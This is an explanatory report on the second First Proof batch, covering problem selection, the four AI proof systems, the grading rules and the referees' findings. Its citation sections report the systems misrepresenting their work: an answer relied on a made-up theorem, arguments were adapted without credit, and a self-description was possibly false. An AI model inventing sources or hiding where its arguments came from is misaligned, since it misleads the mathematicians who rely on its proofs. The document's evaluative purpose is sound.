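# How four AI systems scored on the second First Proof batch of research mathematics problems, June 2026

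## What was the second First Proof batch, and how was it run?

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems that they have solved but not yet published. For its second batch, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten such problems between 28 May and 1 June 2026. Thirty expert mathematicians then graded the proofs without knowing which system had written each one, and the results came out on 10 June. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) described the batch as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. First Proof (2026) has since reported that the best system in a third batch, in October 2026, solved nine out of ten problems.

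### Research-level problems

A proof is an argument that establishes a mathematical statement step by step, with each step resting on earlier ones or on known results. Mathematics contests also ask for proofs, but their questions are designed so that a clever student can finish them in an afternoon. A research-level problem comes up when a mathematician working on something larger needs to know whether a statement is true and cannot find the answer in the literature. The result is often a lemma, a minor theorem used to prove a bigger one. Kolda, who contributed a problem to the first batch, writes in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that working on such problems takes at least a graduate student with specialised knowledge.

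The problems have to be unpublished because AI systems search the literature very well and can recognise an old result in new wording. If the answer is already on the internet, a correct proof may show only that the system found it. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) proposed using questions that had arisen naturally in a mathematician's research and that the mathematician had since solved, but whose answers had never appeared online or in a talk. They acknowledged that this tests only the last and best-defined part of research, because someone else has already chosen the question and built the framework around it.

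A *language model* is a program trained on a huge amount of text to produce text in response to text. Kolda describes it as a system of equations whose weights come from training data. Models read and write text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and AI companies charge by the token. An *API* (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, so software can query a company's model without a person typing into a chat window. A *harness* is software that calls one or more models repeatedly, for instance using one to write a proof and another to look for gaps in it. The model that does the reasoning inside a harness is its *base model*.

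### The first batch

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians posted ten problems online, gave anyone a week to try them with AI, and then released their own solutions. They had no formal grading scheme and no way to check how much human help the AI systems had received. OpenAI, for example, gave its internal model expert feedback on some attempts and had people pick the best of several tries (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

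The scores are uncertain. The organisers' own tests of public models produced two correct proofs (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). OpenAI thought at least five of its own proofs were probably correct. In *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, Moskowitz later reported a collective total of at least six correct proofs and said some of the proofs had been nearly impossible to vet.

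### Who runs First Proof, and who pays

The project's four editors are Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin and Lauren Williams of Harvard, all mathematicians. Abouzaid and Ward conceived the project and brought in the other two. For the second batch they worked through a new nonprofit, the First Proof Foundation.

The first batch had no funding, but the second had philanthropic grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund. OpenAI and Anthropic also donated money without conditions, and a contribution from Google.org was pending. According to the official report, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), First Proof asked for donations from the companies whose systems it was considering for the test. The company money goes towards creating the problems and assessing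 the answers, including modest research funding for each referee. None of it pays First Proof's editors or directors. First Proof sought the philanthropic grants separately so that it could test systems from teams without a company behind them.

OpenAI was still both a donor and the maker of a model under test. Anthropic also donated but did not enter a model, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Readers who worry about OpenAI's dual role have more evidence to examine than usual, because First Proof published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referee reports, the editors' reasoning and the systems' logs. Anyone with the expertise can dispute a grade. The problem authors also promised not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026.

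### How the organisers chose the ten problems

First Proof asked mathematicians in a wide range of fields for problems that take a nonstandard insight to solve. Most of the mathematicians were in the United States, for logistical reasons. Each problem needed a complete human proof of at most eight pages, up from five in the first batch. Gilbert, who wrote one of the candidate problems, recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about twenty.

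Along with the proof, each author supplied a pre-registered statement for a general mathematical audience. It explained what was new in the argument, how the proof worked and how hard the problem was, for example by giving the time it had taken to solve. Recording this before the test stops anyone from underrating or overrating the achievement after seeing an AI's answer. Some authors also made forecasts. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang gave a sufficiently advanced AI a 60–70% chance of finding the right construction for Problem 8, and a 40–50% chance of verifying it properly. Richard Schwartz wrote that a correct solution to Problem 2 unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed".

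From 23 to 30 April, the authors tested their problems on existing public models: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (at the "high" and "xhigh" reasoning settings), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. They wanted to be confident that a model could understand the question, that no standard approach would solve it, and that no similar proof in the literature would reveal the answer. None of the models solved any of the ten problems that went into the benchmark.

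Two candidate problems were dropped at this stage because of existing literature. For one, the model's response immediately reduced the problem to a published result. For the other, a search with a language model found a reference from which the result followed quickly, and the problem's author asked to withdraw it.

All of this screening ran under *zero data retention*, meaning that the model's provider keeps no record of the exchange. In the first batch the organisers had only switched off data sharing, knowing that Google would still hold their queries for three days and OpenAI for thirty. GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's stronger model, was not available under the stricter rule, so nobody screened the problems against it, although it later took part in the test. Gilbert also recalls that the models made no web searches under this arrangement and sometimes invented references. The screening was therefore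 a weaker check for closely related published proofs than it might appear, although it did catch two.

One expert, suggested by the problem's author, also checked each human proof for clarity and correctness, and some authors revised their proofs in response. First Proof then picked ten problems for a balance of fields, places and perceived difficulty, and set aside a smaller group for the public to try from 17 June. Gilbert's problem went into the public group. By then OpenAI was announcing results in combinatorics so fast that she expected models would soon solve the one step they had struggled with.

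The table gives the ten problems with what their authors said beforehand about the difficulty.

| Problem | Field | Authors | Difficulty, by the authors' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability theory | Dariusz Kalociński, Theodore Slaman | Several days |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | Richard Schwartz | Fairly quick for a good graduate student who knows his earlier proof of a related result; perhaps years without it |
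| 3 | Discrete probability | Aleksa Milojević, Benny Sudakov | Hard to judge; needs wide knowledge to spot one connection |
| 4 | Metric geometry | Larry Guth | About two weeks, at a third of his working time |
| 5 | Stochastic partial differential equations | Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly, Lorenzo Zambotti | Four to five weeks |
| 6 | Lattice theory | Joshua Greene, Duncan McCoy | Four to five months |
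| 7 | Combinatorial topology | Sucharit Sarkar | A few hours |
| 8 | Matroids and tropical geometry | Sam Payne, Jidong Wang | Within reach of an advanced graduate student |
| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | Sylvie Corteel, John Lentfer | Not long once one knows a trick from Lentfer's doctoral work |
| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli | Two or three weeks for a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student |

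These estimates are not directly comparable, because some record how long the authors took, others guess how long a student would take, and much depends on what the solver already knows. One referee said that an expert who knew certain recent papers well could have done Problem 1 in a few hours. Still, the problems clearly vary in difficulty, from an afternoon's work to several months of serious effort by two specialists, and this matters when interpreting a score out of ten.

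### The rules of entry

First Proof announced the batch on 14 March and gave interested teams a month to come forward. Each entry had to be code that used an API to call models available to any member of the public by 28 May. A single prompt sent to a single model qualified. The code had to take in all ten problems at once and return its answers within 24 hours with no further interaction. Systems could use any number of tokens but had to log them, and teams had to let First Proof publish the code, logs and output. First Proof also required performance comparable to a single attempt by the best public models.

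The public-models rule kept out some strong candidates. Castelvecchi names Aletheia, Google's specialised system for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was then unreleased. First Proof also turned down offers to test companies' internal models, Moskowitz reports. Williams reasoned that a public service for mathematicians ought to test what mathematicians can actually get. That is sensible, but it doesn't measure the best that AI could do in June 2026, which may have been much better. In the February round, according to Scientific American, companies' internal efforts had done far better than their public models. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs his own informal AI benchmarks, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked the internal models to be tested to find out where the frontier was.

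Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro ran without a harness. The other three were harnesses from academic teams: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus), the UCLA Moonshot Harness and Princeton's Momus.

### The run

The organisers ran everything themselves, the biggest change from February. For each system, they rented a fresh machine in Amazon's cloud, copied over the team's code and a file with the ten problems, and ran the code. The machine could use the internet to call the models and fetch some material, such as PDFs of papers, but only First Proof's operator could connect to it from outside. When the program finished or 24 hours had passed, First Proof collected the answers and logs and shut the machine down. Renting these modest machines cost less than $35 for all the runs together, because the heavy computation happened on the AI companies' own servers.

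The official report rates the systems' autonomy as only "near-guaranteed", presumably because First Proof controlled the code, the prompts and the timing but could not see what happened inside the companies' data centres. Secret human help would have required somebody at a company to recognise the queries as they arrived and add mathematics within a day. That is a much more remote concern than human help was in February, when OpenAI openly described its staff's part in the process.

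Each answer had to be a separate document of at most twelve pages in LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians use. It had to compile without changes, though First Proof tried to fix minor formatting errors. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 6 was an exception to the one-attempt rule, because it came from a separate retry. ProofCouncil returned nothing on that problem after repeated errors from OpenAI's API, so the referees received 39 submissions instead of 40.

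## Which four AI systems were tested, and how did each work?

A language model that attempts a research-level proof in one go often returns an argument that reads well but has a gap. The three academic teams built harnesses to find and repair such gaps. OpenAI entered its model without a harness. ProofCouncil and the UCLA Moonshot Harness used that same OpenAI model, so the test also gives a rough comparison of the model with and without a harness. Momus used a Google model.

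| System | Team | Base model | How it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | One query per problem |
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich, Aarhus and an independent researcher | GPT-5.5 Pro, with some calls to other models | One draft, revised in rounds in response to a critic |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | University of California, Los Angeles | GPT-5.5 Pro | Many calls per problem, with some checking of citations |
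| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Several attempts in parallel, with doubtful steps tested separately |

The usual argument for having a model check its own work is that checking a proof is easier than finding one, so a model should be a better grader than solver. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) accept this for verdicts of right or wrong. They doubt that a grader can measure progress, because a model that can't solve the problem can't tell whether a gap in the proof is a small slip or the whole difficulty. Much of the design of ProofCouncil and Momus deals with unreliable graders.

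### ChatGPT 5.5 Pro

OpenAI's entry used a single query per problem. Sébastien Bubeck and Mehtaab Sawhney were on the company's team, and Sawhney supplied the prompt that First Proof used for all ten problems. The model was instructed to consider the question carefully, work very hard, and not return until it had a complete and rigorous proof. Every intermediate statement needed either a proof or a careful citation. The answer had to be a LaTeX document, organised into lemmas and theorems, that met the literature's usual standards of rigour and scholarship.

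First Proof set the reasoning effort to "xhigh", the highest option, which lets the model reason longer before it answers. Abouzaid and colleagues recorded times for nine problems, which totaled 5.8 hours, or about 39 minutes each.

The prompt has no instructions for partial answers, so the model can admit a gap but isn't required to. ProofCouncil's instructions do require the model to list whatever it has failed to prove.

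### ProofCouncil

Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich led the ProofCouncil team. The other members at the time of the test were Tim Gehrunger, Jasper Dekoninck and Uri Kreitner, also of ETH Zurich; Gergely Bérczi of Aarhus University; and Liam Price, an independent researcher. The team directed two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which wrote the software. First Proof listed the entry as "IMProofBench ProofCouncil". IMProofBench is a collection of research-level proof problems that mathematicians write and review. *IMProofBench* (2025) reported that it had 39 problems, with 30 more nearly ready.

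Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, published the prompts in full, which makes it possible to follow a problem through the system.

The problem goes first to the *author*, a call to GPT-5.5 Pro at the xhigh setting, with web search and a sandbox for running code. The author writes three files, which contain the proof, the bibliography and a set of research notes. The notes include failed approaches, partial results and numerical checks, so that a later call can continue the work. If a lemma looks necessary and there is a plausible way to prove it, the author must try to prove it before listing it as a gap. A closing section lists any remaining gaps, what the author tried, and what it would take to close them. If the question is ambiguous, the author must start by stating its interpretation.

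The draft then goes to the *critic*, another call to GPT-5.5 Pro with the same tools. It is prompted to act as a strict referee, checking the proof paragraph by paragraph for errors, hand-waving and unproved lemmas, and searching the web to check the cited results. Its report ends with a yes-or-no line on whether the proof is ready. Breaking First Proof's formatting rules, for instance by running to a thirteenth page, is enough for a no.

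The author revises the draft in response to the report, and the cycle repeats. The critic keeps the earlier conversation, so it can check whether a revision answers its previous complaints. But it may also become too used to an argument after several drafts, so ProofCouncil clears its memory every three rounds.

If the author gets stuck, for example on a lemma, it can put one question per round to a *council* of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and a separate instance of GPT-5.5 Pro. Each member reads the current files and replies in up to about 600 words, without seeing the others' replies. The critic vets the answers, although Castelvecchi describes the council as vetting or improving them. The council prompt instructs each model to give the sort of help a research collaborator might, such as a different approach or a related result, and to admit uncertainty instead of making something up.

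The author can also give one task per round to a *compute agent*, which runs GPT-5.5 inside Codex. The agent has computer algebra software, including SageMath and GAP, for exact calculations with formulas and algebraic structures. Unlike the author's sandbox, it can access the internet and download papers. It has about an hour per task and keeps its files between rounds. It is useful for testing a proposed lemma on many small cases, since one counterexample saves the author from trying to prove a false statement.

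If the author marks the proof as ready and the critic agrees, ProofCouncil calls a new critic, which sees neither the earlier conversation nor the author's commentary on the draft. This critic must also accept the proof. On Problem 10, it rejected every draft it received, although the critic with memory had accepted versions in seven different rounds.

The loop stops when one of four things happens:

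- the fresh critic accepts the proof;
- the system reaches its maximum number of rounds;
- it uses up its budget;
- it runs out of time.

In the last three cases, ProofCouncil can still submit what it has. For example, its critic never accepted the answer to Problem 3, but the human referees did.

The team built all this on a software library that represents a procedure as a *directed acyclic graph*, a chart of boxes and arrows with no path leading back to an earlier box. A box might be a model call, a piece of code or a check that the LaTeX compiles. A revision loop would lead back, so the library unrolls it into a fixed number of repeated steps. Conditions on the arrows control which boxes run, so the council's box runs only if the author has asked a question. Boxes that don't depend on each other can run at the same time.

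### ProofCouncil's practice problems

To prepare for the test, the team wrote to everyone in ETH Zurich's mathematics department to ask for open problems. Researchers at a few other institutions also contributed. Schmitt told Castelvecchi that 30 problems arrived within days. Three public problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős brought the total to 33.

The team ran three problems one at a time and then three batches of ten, fixing bugs and adjusting prompts along the way. In the first batch, three problems had execution errors. For the last batch, the team raised the limit on rounds from 10 to 200, so that in practice only the 24-hour time limit would stop work on a problem early.

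The researchers who supplied the problems sent back 21 reviews. They judged the solution complete in five cases and promising in two more, which they had not finished checking. In eight they found useful partial progress, and in four they found no errors but little progress. In the other two, ProofCouncil had misread the question and correctly solved an easier one.

Reviewers reported no false proofs among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem. That is impressive for open research problems, but six outputs had not been reviewed, and the prompts changed between runs, so the results don't come from a single fixed system. They also don't show that the critics are reliable. In the First Proof test, a critic accepted a proof of Problem 8 that the referees later rejected.

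The two misreadings point to a weakness in the design. Schmitt and colleagues note that the critic shares the author's reading of the problem, so it is unlikely to notice when that reading is wrong. According to an audit of the logs they had GPT-5.5 Pro carry out, ProofCouncil often got stuck trying to fix one gap in a proof without getting closer to a full solution. Running several author-critic pairs in parallel might help, but would cost far more.

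The team published one result from these runs in detail, a partial solution to Erdős Problem 539. The problem starts with a set of *n* positive integers. For every pair *a* and *b* in the set, *a* is divided by the greatest common divisor of *a* and *b*. The goal is to find the smallest number of different results that a set of *n* integers can give. The set {2, 3, 6}, for example, gives only 1, 2 and 3. Earlier published work had shown that this minimum grows at least as fast as about *n*^(1/2) and no faster than about *n*^(2/3). ProofCouncil proved an upper bound of *n*^(1/2) multiplied by exp(*C*√(log *n*)), where *C* is a constant. The extra factor grows more slowly than any positive power of *n*, so the right exponent is 1/2.

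The proof replaces each integer with the list of exponents in its prime factorisation. Dividing by the greatest common divisor then means subtracting one list from another and changing any negative entries to zero. ProofCouncil starts with a known two-dimensional set of lists that gives the exponent 2/3. It pairs up the lists and arranges copies of these pairs in widely spaced levels. When two pairs come from different levels, the spacing makes about half the entries in the result zero, which limits the number of different results. Repeating the construction gives exponents of 4/7, 8/15 and so on, approaching 1/2.

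Human experts verified the argument, and Codex wrote its main ingredients in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The mathematicians Béla Bollobás and Imre Leader had already announced that 2/3 was not the best exponent, but Schmitt and colleagues know of no written account of that work. The exact rate of growth is still unknown.

### The UCLA Moonshot Harness

The Moonshot team was the largest, with fourteen people from UCLA. Junyi Zhang and Xinjie He were joint first authors, and the six principal investigators included the mathematician Terence Tao and the cryptographer Amit Sahai. First Proof published the source code, but Abouzaid and colleagues don't describe the procedure in their report, except to name GPT-5.5 Pro as the base model. They also mention that many of the harnesses' attempts to check citations failed.

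According to the logs, Moonshot ran for 23.1 hours and generated about 20 million tokens, over 40 times as many as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did on the same ten problems, so it did far more than ask once and tidy up the answer. Its output per problem also varied less than ProofCouncil's, ranging from 0.84 to 3.29 million tokens, compared with 0.14 to 6.43 million. This suggests that Moonshot worked at length even on the easier problems, whereas ProofCouncil could stop as soon as its critics were satisfied.

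A later project gives some idea of what that work involved. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, used AI to find a proof about *unclonable encryption*, a way of encrypting a message in a quantum state so that nobody can split it into two usable copies. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes their tool as a custom UCLA system to help models pursue possible solutions and criticise them. Ananth and Sahai later merged their paper with one by Seyoon Ragavan, who had found a proof separately. The merged paper's statement on AI use, in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (2026), credits harness ideas based partly on Moonshot.

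So Moonshot probably also alternated between developing solutions and criticising them. The later project used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and its harness may have differed in other ways, so we can't infer from it how many attempts Moonshot made at each problem in June or how it chose between them.

### Momus

Sanjeev Arora and Liam Fowl of Princeton entered Momus. They had worked with Dang and colleagues on an earlier version, published in February. That version was designed for contest problems and ran on older Gemini models, so the June code may differ in some details.

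The February paper identifies two ways a loop of solving and grading can go wrong. In a *cognitive plateau*, the grader keeps finding flaws, the solver keeps failing to fix them all, and the grade hardly moves. In a *cognitive well*, repeated revision makes a wrong proof so plausible that the grader mistakes a fatal error for a minor slip.

An earlier harness by Huang and Yang answered one olympiad-style problem with two partial results and an admission that it had no complete solution. Dang and colleagues ran the harness's own grader on this answer 20 times, and it accepted the answer 6 times. After they deleted the admission, the grader never accepted the answer. They concluded that the admission had led the grader to check the partial results rather than whether the answer solved the original problem.

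Momus begins by making four attempts at a proof in parallel. A separate model call grades each attempt, with instructions to assume a proof is wrong until it is shown to be right. If an attempt gets full marks in three separate gradings, Momus accepts it. Otherwise, Momus looks for claims that the best attempts depend on but haven't properly proved, and rewrites each one as a self-contained conjecture. Fresh model calls, which don't see the original proof, then try to prove each conjecture, while others try to disprove it.

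For example, a proof might depend on the claim that some function never takes the same value twice. One set of calls tries to prove this, and another tries to prove that the function does repeat a value. The result goes into a shared memory whichever side succeeds. The next round of solvers can build on the claim if it is true, or give up that approach if it is false. One solver per round works without the memory, in case all the earlier attempts have taken the same wrong approach. The February version allowed up to three rounds. For harder problems, it could run the whole procedure twice and have another call choose between the results.

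When a critic becomes less effective, ProofCouncil brings in a new one, which still sees the whole proof. Momus instead isolates the doubtful step from the rest of the proof, which should make it harder for a persuasive argument to hide a false claim.

Momus also uses unusual prompts, in which named characters argue about the proof within a single model call. Changing a character from "The Formalist" to "The Inquisitor", for instance, makes the grading stricter. These prompts made little difference to the solver, which averaged 5.10 out of 7 with them on easier contest problems and 4.92 with a conventional prompt.

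The grader's strictness mattered more. On a benchmark of 1,000 AI solutions with human grades, Momus wrongly approved 17% of the flawed ones, while a standard automatic grader wrongly approved 32% even with a reference solution. But Momus also rejected 26% of the good solutions, compared with 6% for the standard grader. Dang and colleagues think this tradeoff is worth it, because a wrong rejection only leads to another round, while a wrong approval can end the search.

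With Gemini 3.0 Pro, the February version scored 67.1% on 30 hard olympiad-style problems. To see whether the conjectures had helped, the team reran problems that a version using an older model had solved, this time without the conjecture step and with no more tokens than before. In one selection of these runs, six fell short of full marks and five finished with 0 or 1 out of 7. The comparison somewhat favours the conjectures, because the team only chose problems on which the full version had succeeded and had proved at least one conjecture.

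The Momus team reported that technical faults had corrupted the June runs. It said at least four calls showed signs of an unforeseen timeout or *race condition*, a bug in which the outcome depends on which process finishes first. One sign was that the controlling software had inserted "Disclaimer" statements into some outputs.

It is hard to say how much damage this did. Four calls are probably a small share of a run that generated 78 million tokens, but Momus passes results from one stage to the next, so one bad call could spoil a lot of later work. Abouzaid and colleagues also don't identify the affected problems.

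### The systems that did not take part

OpenAI was the only large company to enter. The public-models rule kept out the full Claude Mythos and Google's Aletheia. Aletheia would have been a particularly useful comparison, because it drafts, checks and revises proofs much as the academic harnesses do, but with a customised Gemini model that outsiders couldn't use. In the February olympiad-style test, it was the only system to beat Momus when human experts did the grading.

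Public models from Google and Anthropic served as Momus's base model and as members of ProofCouncil's council. But nobody entered Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7 on its own, so neither has a score to compare with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's. Google also supported the teams behind both systems. It gave ETH Zurich an unrestricted gift and free use of Gemini, and Google DeepMind helped fund the February work on Momus.

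Another academic harness, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, was also missing from the test. In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that records the unresolved gaps in a proof, ranks them by severity and works on the most severe first. They report that human experts accepted its solutions to eight of the ten problems in the second batch. First Proof neither ran nor graded that attempt, and Zhao and colleagues warn that differences in budgets, base models and grading make comparisons between systems uncertain.

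## How were the proofs graded, and what counted as solved?

First Proof graded the 39 submissions much as a mathematics journal reviews papers. Specialists read each proof and recommended a verdict, and the project's four editors then made the final decision. A submission counted as solved if its mathematics was correct or needed only small repairs. Bad writing or missing attribution could keep a proof from getting the top verdict but couldn't make it fail.

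### The referees

The problem authors suggested mathematicians who knew the field well enough to judge the answers. First Proof recruited three referees for each problem after several rounds of invitations. The referees, whose names remain secret, met at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications on 4 and 5 June. The editors finished their work by 8 June.

Each submission got a random animal name, such as Ocelot, Badger or Marmot, and only the editors could see which system had produced it. The editors assigned each submission two or three referees depending on how intricate it looked, relying partly on quick opinions from the problem authors. They asked the referees to give the most weight to correctness, and also to comment on novelty, exposition and citations. Referees could ask each other to clarify the mathematics, but had to make their own judgements.

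The blinding did not extend to the editors, who knew which system had written each proof when they turned the referees' reports into a verdict. The reports are published, so outsiders can check them for favouritism. One referee on Problem 2 complained that a submission had cited other papers but not "mine". The missing paper was by Richard Schwartz, who set the problem, so he seems to have refereed answers to it. He was the person best placed to recognise his own arguments, but he was not a neutral judge of whether he deserved a citation. Both referees of ProofCouncil's answer to the same problem objected to the missing credit.

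Two days is very fast for reviewing a proof, which usually takes journals half a year or more, according to Scientific American. But each referee had at most four answers to read, all to the same problem and none longer than twelve pages. Many of the reports compare an answer with the author's own proof, so the referees evidently knew at least one argument that worked. Knowing that argument helps less when a system takes a new approach, and they may have missed a few errors.

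### The four verdicts

The referees chose among four ratings, and the editors used the same four for their verdicts:

- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining objections are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** the proof has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but there is a flaw in carrying it out that would take significant effort to repair.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

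The first two grades counted as solved, so the most important distinction was between minor and major revisions. Some referees asked the editors how to tell the two apart. For a proof with a mathematical error or gap, the editors told them to imagine that a mathematician who knew the area had fixed it. The proof needed minor revisions if the referee would trust the fix without reviewing it, and major revisions if the referee would want to see the correction first.

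For example, one referee couldn't follow a step in Moonshot's proof for Problem 2, but the step followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks, and the proof passed. On Problem 10, a referee thought ProofCouncil's approach was correct but estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix the write-up. That proof received a grade of major revisions, so it failed.

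The test is sensible, but to apply it, referees must predict what someone else could do. A specialist who has often made similar repairs may accept a gap that another specialist would want closed. Scientific American called the passing standard "somewhat murky" and reported that some answers were borderline.

The editors gave no formula for combining the recommendations, but they rarely needed one because the referees usually agreed. On Problem 1, however, one referee rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless and the other asked for minor revisions. The editors chose minor revisions.

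### A floor for correct proofs

The editors also told the referees that a comprehensible and mathematically correct solution should get a grade of minor revisions or better, "however bad the exposition or citations".

The second verdict therefore covers both proofs with a small mathematical error and proofs that have no error but are badly written or fail to credit their sources. Abouzaid and colleagues distinguish the two kinds by colour in their chart of the referees' recommendations, but the editors give both the same verdict.

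Of the 17 submissions that passed, 12 got minor revisions. For most of those 12, the editors' summaries mention no mathematical error that needed fixing, only complaints about the writing and citations.

Moonshot's answer to Problem 7 is the clearest example of a proof that passed despite being poorly written. The problem asks whether a certain kind of space can always shrink continuously to a point, and Moonshot correctly showed that the answer is no. The referees agreed that the arguments were right but that the proof was not fit to publish as written. It was far too long, and it used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, so the referees had to guess that it meant a condition from the problem statement. It also cited two standard textbooks in a way that implied one of their authors had discovered a well-known theorem. One referee judged it the most poorly written of the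 four answers and the least like a mathematician's work.

So Moskowitz's description of this verdict as "publishable with minor revisions" is a little misleading. Gilbert left the planning workshop expecting a stricter standard, under which the proofs would "have to get citations correct". The plan may have changed after that, or she may have misunderstood it (she admits to forgetting what major revisions meant).

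### Missing credit on Problems 1 and 2

Mathematicians cite earlier work to give credit and so that readers can look up a result instead of checking it from scratch. All four systems often failed to cite carefully, despite instructions to do so.

Problem 1 was to determine whether there is a mathematical structure with a certain combination of properties, involving its symmetries and how easily they can be described. Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave similar, correct proofs that there is. Neither cited a paper by the logician Turetsky on coding information in a structure's symmetries, which uses a closely related technique. The referees also listed two later papers that the answers should have cited, one by Csima and Rossegger and one by Alvir, Greenberg, Harrison-Trainor and Turetsky. Every referee who read either proof asked for minor revisions because of the missing citations.

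The referees couldn't be sure that the systems had used Turetsky's work. One thought it "reasonably likely", because the problem and the title of Turetsky's paper share several keywords. In that referee's view, not citing the paper was a serious oversight if a system knew of it, but a much smaller offence if the system had rediscovered the technique and just searched the literature poorly.

There is much less doubt about Problem 2. Schwartz had adapted it from a theorem in his own paper on Möbius bands, the loops made by joining the ends of a strip after a half twist. He wrote beforehand that an AI would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate the argument into a new setting. ProofCouncil, Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all did the second. This was a legitimate way to solve the problem and took real mathematical work, but none of the three credited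 the source of the argument.

ProofCouncil adapted parts of Schwartz's paper line by line. It kept his terms "T-patterns" and "bends", and even his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited him. The editors commented that a journal would probably reject a human author's paper immediately for this. Moonshot reproduced his arguments, lightly disguised, with the same four labels. Its bibliography listed older works by Sadowsky and Wunderlich but nothing by Schwartz. The first half of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof followed Schwartz closely, but it cited his paper only as background for the second half.

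All three proofs passed with minor revisions. Williams, one of the editors, told Scientific American that if the author were human, "one might call it plagiarism". She hopes that mathematicians can press AI companies to make their products follow scientific ethics.

### Citation errors by system

Abouzaid and colleagues also tallied the citation problems that referees found in each submission. A *missing* citation is a work that the answer should have cited but didn't. An *incorrect* citation is wrong, doesn't support the claim, or refers to something that doesn't exist. Some answers had both faults. The table below combines this tally with the editors' written summary of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 4, which relied on a made-up theorem.

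| System | Answers graded | Missing citations | Incorrect citations | Either fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Moonshot | 10 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Momus | 10 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Referees found a citation problem in 24 of the 39 answers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had one on every problem except Problem 7.

ProofCouncil and Moonshot used the same base model as OpenAI's entry, and they had far fewer incorrect citations but about as many missing ones. Ten problems are too few to be confident about this, but a plausible reason is that a critic can look up every reference in a draft and see whether it supports the claim, whereas noticing a missing reference requires finding a paper that the draft never mentions.

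Momus had the lowest count, but only one of its answers passed and several went wrong before there was much to cite, so the count doesn't show that its scholarship was the best. On Problem 4, for instance, it stated two false inequalities on the first page. Its answer to Problem 9 had no bibliography and only one citation, which was to the wrong paper.

Very different faults also get the same mark in the tally. ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 5 is marked for a missing citation, apparently because the referees wanted it to cite a paper where it used one of that paper's lemmas. All three referees still rated the proof essentially flawless. ProofCouncil's line-by-line adaptation of Schwartz is also marked for a missing citation.

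Incorrect citations can do more damage than missing ones, because a proof that depends on a nonexistent theorem has a gap. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 4 wrongly attributed to an earlier paper a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, then easily deduced the result. Its answer to Problem 5 cited a result as holding everywhere when the result holds only *almost everywhere*, meaning that there may be a negligible set of exceptions, and those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. Both answers got a reject.

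ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also made a citation error on Problem 2, crediting Sadowsky with a smooth construction he hadn't produced. Halpern and Weaver had produced one in 1977, so an editor could swap the reference, and the referees decided not to lower the verdict. In practice, the floor protected proofs that failed to give credit, but not proofs that used citations in place of an argument nobody had made.

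### Long on the easy parts, short on the hard ones

The referees repeatedly noticed that the systems proved routine steps meticulously but rushed through the hardest ones. Sometimes an answer justified a key claim only by saying that it followed from "standard arguments". Srivastava, another editor, told Moskowitz that the answers had an unusual "texture", with many citations for routine steps and less detail where the reader most needed it.

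Moonshot was particularly prone to explaining the obvious. Its answer to Problem 9 justified one step with the equation (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. On Problem 1, it proved statements so obvious that no mathematician would have proved them, and the referees found the answer so pedantic that they sometimes lost track of the argument. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 8 was pleasant to read, but it spent a long time on easy material and gave only a vague paragraph to the most important step.

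Human authors usually give more detail where the argument gets difficult, so a referee can use the amount of detail to decide where to look. With these proofs, doing so could lead the referee to the wrong place.

None of the answers to Problems 2 and 7 had figures, which mathematicians in those areas expect and, on Problem 2, need to follow the constructions. ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 1 included a description of its own strategy partway through, which a referee thought was misleading at best and possibly false. The details around it were correct. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 9 listed the right references at the end but didn't cite them in the text, where it called some results "standard" that had only appeared in recent papers. That made the proof harder to check and less fair to the people who had proved those results.

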